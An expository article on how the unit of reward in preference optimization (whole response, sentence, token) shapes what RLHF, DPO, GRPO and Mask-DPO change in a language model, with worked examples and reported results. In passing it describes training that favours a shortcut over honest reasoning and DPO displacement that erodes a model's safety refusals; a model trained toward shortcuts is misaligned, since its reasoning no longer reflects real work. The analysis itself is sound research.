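# How reward granularity shapes what preference optimization changes in a language model

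## How models learn from preferences, and the units a reward can attach to

Preference optimization adjusts a language model after its initial training, using judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. The judgement may come from a person, another model or an automatic check, and it may concern a whole answer, a sentence or a single word. Reward granularity is the size of the piece of output that receives its own reward. It affects which parts of a model's behaviour training changes, though less directly than one might expect.

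### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. Reinforcement learning has its own words for this: the model is a policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

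log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | sₜ)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its token at position t, and sₜ everything that comes before that token.

Pretraining raises the probability of each next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that it weights every token equally, regardless of quality, so it doesn't train the model to favour good answers over bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

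The classic method for that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, then keep a frozen copy, the reference model, to measure later drift. Annotators then compare responses to the same prompt. Each comparison yields a preference pair, one preferred response and one rejected. In OpenAI's early version, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs.

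A separate network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any response a score r. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points means about 95 per cent. A preference pair doesn't record which word or sentence tipped the annotator's choice, and the choices are noisy. In an Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

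In mathematics and programming, a checker can replace the reward model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rule, which extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it equals the known answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. Two popular methods also start from judgements of whole responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

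### The policy gradient

Training aims at a higher expected reward, meaning the average over every response the policy might give, weighted by how probable each one is. Nobody can list all those responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over sampled responses, which a computer can estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, carry the derivation through to the form that most methods share:

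∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected reward, and E is an average over sampled responses. The term ∇ log p(yₜ | sₜ) is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make token yₜ more probable after the text sₜ. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the token did than expected. The procedure samples a response, goes through it token by token, and adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. Each token's adjustment is scaled by the size of its advantage.

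Training could use the raw reward instead of the advantage, but the updates would be noisier. If every response to a prompt scores between 8 and 10, raw rewards push up the probability of every sampled response. Subtracting the expected score of 9 means that only responses that score above 9 are pushed up. This reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, because token probabilities always sum to one and the effects of subtracting the same amount from every score cancel on average.

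Lambert contrasts instruction tuning, which updates the model per token towards a specific text, with RLHF, which tunes whole responses. Wang and colleagues write both as a sum over tokens, with a coefficient on each token's gradient. In instruction tuning, the coefficient is 1 everywhere. In the simplest reinforcement learning, it is the reward for the whole response, copied to every token. Lambert's contrast is therefore a fair one about where the coefficients come from. All of these updates act on tokens, but the methods differ in how much they distinguish one token from another.

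With a single reward at the end of a response, the advantages may barely distinguish one token from another. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that if the estimates of expected reward are small relative to the reward itself, nearly all the advantages in a response take the reward's sign, so the update pushes the probabilities of nearly all its tokens in the same direction. The premise will not always hold, since good estimates of expected reward would make the advantages less uniform.

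### Measuring drift, token by token

A policy that chases a learned score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The standard restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the policy and q for the reference model,

KL(p ‖ q) = E[ log ( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

where the average runs over responses drawn from the policy. The value is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Take one position where the reference model splits evenly between two tokens and the policy has moved to 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence there is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, and the constant β sets how tightly the reference model holds the policy.

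For a whole response the logarithm splits up as before, into one log-ratio per token. Fix the text before position t and average that position's log-ratio over the tokens the policy might choose next. The result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. So

KL(whole response) = E[ Σₜ KL( p(· | sₜ) ‖ q(· | sₜ) ) ]

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, get steadier measurements by computing the exact divergence at each position instead of scoring only the sampled tokens. They tuned GPT-2, a small older model, towards positive film reviews and measured its divergence from its starting point. Both methods gave an average of 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.11 with the exact computation and 0.16 with the sampled tokens alone.

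A total of 6.76 could come from a few positions where the two models differ greatly or from many where they differ slightly. Only the per-token terms show where the behaviour changed.

### The unit judged, the unit credited, the unit restrained

In papers, the labels "token-level" and "sequence-level" can refer to any of three separate choices about a method. The first is the unit that a person, model or checker judges. The second is the unit that receives credit, meaning the stretch of text over which the advantage stays constant. Deciding how much each part of the text contributed to the reward is called credit assignment. The third is the unit at which training restrains the update, by clipping or by a penalty. Clipping stops the update from pushing a piece of text's probability further once it has moved a set fraction from its value when the text was sampled.

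RLHF with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, long the standard algorithm) gives the whole response a single score, places it on the final token, and applies a separate KL penalty to each token. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come from each unfinished text, and the algorithm uses those predictions to compute an advantage for each token. PPO also applies clipping to each token separately.

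GRPO and MiniRL both train without a critic. MiniRL is a deliberately simple algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* after finding reliable critics hard, perhaps impossible, to train at scale. Both methods turn one score per response into one advantage shared by every token, but they clip token by token. Zheng and colleagues defend this combination as a good approximation to optimizing whole responses, provided the policy stays close to the version that generated the text. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) is more critical of it, because the per-token importance ratio (a token's current probability over its probability when sampled) was originally paired with a per-token advantage, which these methods lack. Shen and colleagues recommend using compatible units for assigning credit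 and limiting policy updates, but know of no general rule for choosing them.

The KL penalty can also be applied by sequence or by token, and Zhang and Ba (2026) compare the two in *EMA Policy Gradient*. The sequence-level version penalizes each token for its own divergence and for that of every later token, while the token-level version penalizes it only for its own. In a ten-token response, the third token's penalty therefore includes eight log-ratios under the sequence-level version and one under the token-level version. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level version for long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards, even though the sequence-level version gives the true gradient of the stated objective. Shah and colleagues' results favor the sequence-level version. They trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the one arrangement that followed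 the sequence-level gradient correctly produced better models, both in mathematics and outside it. Their responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so length may explain the disagreement. Zhang and Ba's main reported gain, from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent on a set of olympiad problems, also involved a moving reference model, so that result alone doesn't show which penalty is better.

A KL penalty can fail to restrain the model if it is implemented incorrectly. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio directly, as if it were a per-token KL penalty, gives a gradient that averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting an expected score from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that this version did not restrain an eight-billion-parameter model.

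The term "token-level loss" also causes confusion. It refers to how the algorithm aggregates the loss across responses, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) treats as a design choice separate from the reward. A method can therefore have a token-level loss without a token-level reward.

### A ten-token example

If a user asks about the first Moon landing, a model might reply, "Apollo 11 landed safely. That was 1968. Armstrong walked first." If we count each word or number as one token and ignore punctuation, the three sentences have 4, 3 and 3 tokens. The only mistake is token 7, "1968", which should be "1969". We assign an advantage of −1 to the unit containing the mistake and 0 to everything else.

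| Where the fault is charged | Tokens the update pushes down | Correct tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 to 10 (everything) | 9 |
| Sentence | 5 to 7 (That, was, 1968) | 2 |
| Token | 7 (1968) | 0 |

Lowering the probability of 1968 does not by itself teach the model to answer 1969, because the lost probability goes to the other candidates. Suppose the model gives 1968 a probability of 50 per cent, 1969 30 per cent and 1970 20 per cent. One unit-sized step on the raw scores behind those probabilities lowers 1968 to about 32 per cent and raises 1969 to about 43. If 1970 had been the runner-up, that wrong year would have gained the most.

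Tokens with equal advantages can still receive updates of different sizes. A token that was almost certain, such as "was" after "That", hardly changes in probability. Shen and colleagues note that improbable tokens produce the largest gradients, whether or not they affected the outcome. When the whole response is penalized, much of the damage therefore falls on open choices of wording, such as "safely".

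Scoring whole responses works better than the response row suggests. Suppose the model writes 1968 in half its answers and 1969, the right date, in the other half, with advantages of −1 and +1, and that nothing else affects the date or the score. The word "safely" is then pushed down in half the samples and up by the same amount in the other half, so over many samples the pushes cancel. The pushes on the years do not cancel, because 1968 is always penalized and 1969 always rewarded. One score per response can therefore identify the faulty token eventually, by comparison across answers, but the signal is noisy, and the noise becomes serious when samples are few and responses long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on a recent mathematics competition.

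The sentence and token rows may be too favourable, because they assume that credit stays within the unit that was judged, and often it does not. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, and Wang and colleagues define each token's return as the sum of all the step rewards from that token onward. A penalty at the end of the second sentence therefore lowers the return of all seven tokens, including those in the first sentence. A penalty on token 7 alone affects the same seven, so in this case the finer judgement does not produce equally fine credit. Spreading the penalty this way is reasonable to a degree, since an early choice can cause a later mistake, and a good critic would remove the part of the blame that the early tokens do not deserve.

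Whether a token is at fault depends on what it is compared with. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between what the model wrote and a stated alternative. By that definition, the token 1968 has negative credit compared with 1969, the correct year, but zero credit compared with 1970, which is equally wrong. The date may also span several tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a year such as 2024 can take one to four tokens, depending on how the system divides text.

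An update aimed at particular tokens can also change what the model writes elsewhere, because every token's probability comes from the same weights. An update aimed only at 1968 in this answer could also make the model less likely to write 1968 in an answer about the Prague Spring, where it is correct. An update aimed at the whole response could, after enough samples, leave almost everything but the date unchanged. Whether a finer reward produces a narrower change in practice cannot be determined from the formulas and has to be measured in trained models.

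## One score for the whole response

DPO and GRPO both use judgements of whole responses to update token probabilities. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while GRPO samples new responses during training.

### DPO: learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective that RLHF already used: the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

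p*(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here q is the reference model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities but inflates those of high-reward responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( p*(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is an implicit reward, r̂(y) = β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ), where p is the policy in training. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

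L = −log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) )

and its gradient is

∇L = −β w [ ∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x) ],  with w = σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) )

Training steps against this gradient, pushing the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down. The weight w depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when the implicit reward of y⁺ is three points higher than that of y⁻, leaving the pair with little further influence, and rises to about 0.95 when it is three points lower. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

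The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in y⁺ gets the same coefficient, βw, and every token in y⁻ gets −βw. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO does this whether or not a particular token caused the rejection.

Overlap between the two responses can make the update more precise. Suppose y⁺ and y⁻ are both the ten-token answer about Apollo 11, except that y⁺ gives the year as 1969 and y⁻ gives it as 1968. The first six tokens and their contexts are identical, so their gradient terms cancel exactly. The update acts on the two years and, to some extent, on "Armstrong walked first", which follows a different year in each response. Two independently written answers usually diverge within a few words, and after that no terms cancel exactly.

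### GRPO: scoring against the group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to do without PPO's critic. For each question the algorithm samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and scores them all. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

and the algorithm assigns this number to every token in the response.

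For example, a model might write a group of four responses to a question about the total price of four pens at £3 each and a notebook at £5. A checker gives each response 1 if its final answer is 17 and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, plus 5 makes 17 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 18 | 0 | −1.73 |
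| 4 × 3 = 11, and 11 + 5 = 17 | 1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. *OR Else* (2026) notes that these values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians often do for small samples, would give +0.5 and −1.5.

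The division also affects how much each question counts. For groups of five, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) lists an advantage of +1.79 for a lone correct response and +0.45 for each of four correct responses. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### What the score reinforces by accident

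The third response in the table multiplies correctly and then adds incorrectly, but both steps get −1.73. The last response makes two mistakes that cancel out, and both mistakes get +0.58.

In this group, the correct step "4 × 3 = 12" appears in two rewarded responses and one penalized response, so the pushes on it add up to 0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73, or about −0.58. The false step "4 × 3 = 11" appears once and gets +0.58. Based on this group alone, the update makes the correct multiplication less likely and the wrong one more likely.

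*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes the same arithmetic in terms of steps. When several responses share an opening, GRPO in effect gives that opening a reward equal to the average reward of those responses. Here the correct multiplication averages two-thirds, while the wrong one averages 1 because of a single lucky sample. So GRPO does compare steps, but it estimates each step's reward from only the responses that share it. In long free-form answers, few responses share more than their opening words.

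DPO has the same problem when the better response contains a sentence with a mistake or the worse one contains a good sentence. Mask-DPO, a later variant, leaves such sentences out of the loss.

### Why training still works

The errors shrink as samples accumulate. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that when the only reward is final success, the true advantage of a step equals how much it changes the probability of success. It also shows that GRPO's update, averaged over many samples, approximates the true policy gradient divided by the standard deviation of success on that question. The cancellation in the Apollo 11 example follows from this, because wording that doesn't change the probability of success gets an average push of zero.

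Suppose the model multiplies correctly 75 per cent of the time. It reaches 17 in 80 per cent of its answers after a correct multiplication and in 10 per cent after a wrong one, so its overall success rate is 62.5 per cent. The correct step raises the chance of success by 17.5 points and the wrong step lowers it by 52.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives average advantages of +0.36 and −1.08. Over many groups the average advantages have the correct signs, although the signs were reversed in the group of four.

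*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a general version. If c is the share of responses with correct reasoning, a is their success rate and b is the success rate of the rest, the expected advantage of correct reasoning is

(1 − c)(a − b) / σ

where σ is here the standard deviation of the rewards. The result holds for models that seldom reason correctly at first, provided a is larger than b. That condition is an assumption about the task. On a yes-or-no question bad reasoning may succeed half the time, which narrows the gap, and if a shortcut beats honest working the gap is negative and training favours the shortcut.

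### When the averaging fails

Noise is the simplest reason, especially with long responses and small groups, and dividing by the standard deviation can add to it. This division multiplies the gradient by 2 for a question with a 50 per cent success rate and by about 4.6 for one with a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent, where the signal in a small group depends on one or two unusual responses.

More samples do not stop training from reinforcing text that accompanies success without causing it. If a style is more common among correct answers, averaging preserves the push towards it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. GRPO's advantages favoured responses that resembled the model's explicit "thinking" mode, and a single GRPO step shifted its internal activations towards that mode. The shift measured +0.0075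 with all the responses, +0.0072 with only the correct ones and +0.0057 with only the wrong ones. These shifts are tiny, but they are in the same direction whether training rewards correct answers or penalizes wrong ones.

DPO is more vulnerable than GRPO to accidental correlations when its pairs are fixed. If the preferred responses in a dataset happen to contain more bullet points, every pass through the data repeats that correlation. GRPO draws fresh samples, so an accidental correlation may disappear.

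Averaging also explains little about how an update affects unsampled text through the shared weights. This effect matters a good deal for both methods.

### Reading token rewards out of DPO

Although DPO receives only one judgement per pair, the trained model offers a number for every token. The implicit reward is a sum, with the term β log( p(yₜ | sₜ) / q(yₜ | sₜ) ) for the token at position t. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that these terms can serve as token rewards. For the policy that is optimal under some token-level reward r, they showed that

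β log( p*(yₜ | sₜ) / q(yₜ | sₜ) ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the value of the text so far, meaning the reward still to come under the best policy, after the KL penalty. The left-hand side is therefore an advantage, which combines the token's own reward with the change in value it causes. When we sum the advantages over a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so its value cancels when we compare them, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss. In principle, DPO can therefore learn the best policy for any token-level reward from comparisons of whole responses alone.

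To test this in a real model, Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, whose writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position, then computed the log-ratio of each token in both versions. The log-ratios changed at the altered tokens and stayed about the same elsewhere. The second error still stood out from the tokens around it, so the model had not simply lowered the log-ratio of every token after the first error.

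This evidence is suggestive but qualitative. It consists of a coloured illustration and a few more examples in an appendix, with no error rate, and the paper calls for a larger study. The experiment also differs from the theorem, because the equation describes an optimal policy, whereas a finite dataset only constrains totals. If a pair's label requires a lead of two points, one token could supply all of it or fifty tokens could supply 0.04 each, and the loss for that pair would be the same. Only comparisons across many pairs can narrow down how the lead is divided among tokens.

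Later tests of the implicit reward have been less encouraging. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared it with separately trained reward models of two to seven billion parameters and found that it consistently did worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues. Their comparison was unusually clean because the two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and starting network and differ only in how they compute the score. The implicit reward model often generalized worse when the wording changed, and also on data like that used in training. Both studies tested how well the models ranked whole responses, so neither directly refutes the claim about individual tokens. But the reliance on superficial cues gives reason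 to doubt that the implicit reward can reliably identify which tokens were at fault.

### Large shifts on a few tokens

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used the same log-ratios, without the factor β, to see where DPO changes a model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 preference pairs and varied β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. Moderately weak constraints worked best on AlpacaEval2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The score of the model based on Mistral 7B rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at β = 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, peaked at β = 0.02 and degenerated completely at β = 0.005.

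The token measurements help explain why the useful range is so narrow. Most tokens became somewhat less probable, while a small share changed enormously, and that share grew as the constraint weakened. For some tokens, the average log-ratio reached about −10, so the trained model gave them roughly 22,000 times less probability than the reference model did. Reinforcement learning can also change only a small share of token choices.

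The loss makes such extremes possible. To score one point higher than the rejected response at β = 0.1, the preferred response needs a total log-ratio that is 10 higher. At β = 0.01, it needs one that is 100 higher. The loss does not require the model to spread this difference evenly across tokens.

The KL divergence also rises surprisingly little when a token's probability falls almost to zero. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 20 per cent at some position, and the policy cuts this by a factor of 22,000 and redistributes the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The divergence at that position is only about 0.22, less than for the shift from an even split to 90 and 10 per cent. Cutting the probability by the same factor again would add almost nothing, because the divergence weights each token by the policy's own probability, which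 is already close to zero. Liu and colleagues concluded that a constraint on the whole sequence does not effectively prevent extreme differences at individual tokens.

The end-of-sequence token, which the model produces to stop writing, lost the most among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, and it lost more when the constraint was weaker. At β = 0.01, the average response of the Mistral-based model grew from 205 to 359 in length. A version of the loss with no reference model produced an average of 745 and a lower score, so the reference model was limiting length, though imperfectly. The model had learned a general preference for longer answers from the annotators' choices, and a large part of that preference showed up at the end-of-sequence token.

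### How one score affects length

Search over a DPO model can exaggerate the same tendency. In the Reddit experiments, Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors used beam search, which keeps several partial responses in play and looks for the most probable one. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against the summaries that humans had preferred by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, as one would expect if the implicit reward overvalues length.

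In GRPO, length effects depend partly on how the objective is averaged. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1.73 therefore contributes −0.0173 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00173 if it has 1,000. As a result, correct answers are reinforced more strongly per token when they are short, and wrong answers are penalized less per token when they are long.

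*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries have adopted a different rule, which averages over all the tokens in the group at once. Each token then counts equally whatever the length of its response, so a long response carries more weight in total. *PrAg-PO* describes this as fairer credit assignment, but it is fairer only between long and short responses.

Neither rule deals with text that comes after the answer. If a model reaches 17 and then writes another 200 tokens rechecking it, the rechecking gets the same positive advantage as the calculation. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as one way GRPO can encourage overthinking. Its analysis uses a simplified, unclipped version of the update and requires that continuing past the answer be more common in responses that score above average. When it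 is, the extra text gets credit on average as well as in single samples.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the loss still decreases if the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 50. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

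Some decline follows from the usual training procedure. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses are typical of what the reference model writes. *From r to Q* points out that the average log-ratio over text drawn from the reference model equals −KL(q ‖ p), which is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model splits evenly between two tokens and the policy has moved to 90 and 10 per cent, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and their average under the reference model is −0.51. In the Reddit experiments, skipping the initial fine-tuning removed most of the downward trend.

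That can't be the whole explanation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect, which they call likelihood displacement, using a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and responses of one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The gains went mostly to variants such as "yes", so that case was harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect also appeared in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

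Their explanation concerns the geometry of the model's internal representations. In a simplified version, words lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Each word's score changes by its position times that movement, so "Never" falls by 2, "No" falls by 1 and "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has risen relative to both.

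When a response is one token long, rewarding the response is the same as rewarding the token. Finer rewards alone therefore cannot rule out displacement, which comes partly from how the model represents the alternative responses.

Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses the model represented most differently prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Training on clearly distinct pairs from another source also prevented the drop.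 Displacement may often be harmless on general instruction data, where DPO improves models despite it.

Pairs that differ in a single word confine DPO's update to the point where they differ, but these results suggest that training on them may also displace probability to a third answer if the model represents the two responses similarly. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this displacement, whereas a measure based on the model's internal representations ranked it correctly.

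Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others with similar meaning. With many pairs together, updates for one response also affected related responses, which the paper proposes as a further cause of displacement. The problem persists despite several attempted fixes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as critical, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to go to zero.

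GRPO directly gives correct responses a positive advantage, but a milder form of the effect still appears. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to one mathematics question at a time and measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed. Some barely rose, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share fell. The worst cases tended to be questions whose wrong answers were nearly right. In one, which asked for the number of odd primes below 30, GRPO penalized an entire failed response that had listed the primes and explained the method correctly but then left 29 out of the final list.

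Training on positive advantages alone, which removes every penalty, usually raised the probability of correct responses much more than ordinary GRPO did. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics tests, against 41.1 with GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens of wrong answers that seemed most likely to make correct answers less probable, judging by the model's internal representations. That raised the average to 41.9. For a three-billion-parameter model the average rose from 33.9 to 36.3, but nearly all of that gain came from one small test, AMC, on which scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The evidence that selective penalties protect correct responses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve mathematical performance.

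In models that use tools, the same process can make training collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO penalized those searches along with the mistakes that followed. Correct answers also contain good searches, so the rewards for them should partly offset the penalties. But wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability produce large gradients, and where their representations resemble those of correct answers, the penalties also lower the probability of the correct answers. The probability of correct responses stayed flat at first and declined from about step 60, even as rewards kept rising. After step 120 it fell sharply,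 the model began to write nonsense in place of search queries, and training collapsed.

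## Rewards for sentences, steps and segments

GRPO can give a good search the same score as a mistake that follows it, and so penalize the search. Scoring each part of the response separately could avoid this, but developers then need a way to divide the response into segments and score each one.

### Where one segment ends and the next begins

Punctuation gives the simplest boundaries. Sentences suit factual writing because a sentence usually makes a checkable claim, and line breaks suit worked mathematics. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens is just as easy, but it can split a calculation.

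Other methods divide the text where the next token is hard to predict. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ends a segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 90 per cent. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It starts a new segment at each token whose entropy is above 1.75, on the assumption that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. In natural logarithms, that cutoff would correspond to nearly six equally likely tokens.

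*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a parser to divide the text into grammatical segments such as noun phrases and verb phrases. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model marks the boundaries between its own thoughts as it writes, because externally imposed boundaries may leave a thought incomplete. For agents, *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work at the model's interactions with its environment and multiplies the GRPO advantage by a different factor in each segment.

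A segment's score can come from people, from a model trained to annotate text, from sampled continuations that show how often the text so far leads to success, or from dividing up the score for the whole response. Zhang sorts 56 credit-assignment methods separately by unit and by scoring method, but the two choices constrain each other. An annotator needs a complete claim to judge, whereas sampled continuations can start from any point in the text, even the middle of a word.

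### Mask-DPO: leaving sentences out of the loss

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used sentence-level judgements to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. An annotator model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence as factually correct, free of facts, contradictory or unverifiable, and the first two labels counted as correct. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected one.

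Ordinary DPO could train on these pairs. Mask-DPO changes which sentences enter the loss:

L = −log σ( β Σ ρ(correct sentences in y⁺) − β Σ ρ(incorrect sentences in y⁻) )

Here ρ is a sentence's log-ratio, given all the text before it. Mask-DPO excludes incorrect sentences in the preferred response and correct sentences in the rejected one. If a preferred response has three sentences and only the second is wrong, DPO raises the probability of all three, whereas Mask-DPO raises only that of the first and third.

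However, the second sentence is still in the context, so the update raises the probability of the third sentence given text that contains a mistake. Every token in an unmasked sentence also gets the same coefficient, whether it states a fact or joins two clauses.

Gu and colleagues tested the trained models on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data. They used ANAH-v2 and a second evaluator, FactScore, which measures the proportion of individual facts that are correct.

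| Model | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | ANAH-v2 score (%) | FactScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| Plain DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53 | 25.56 |

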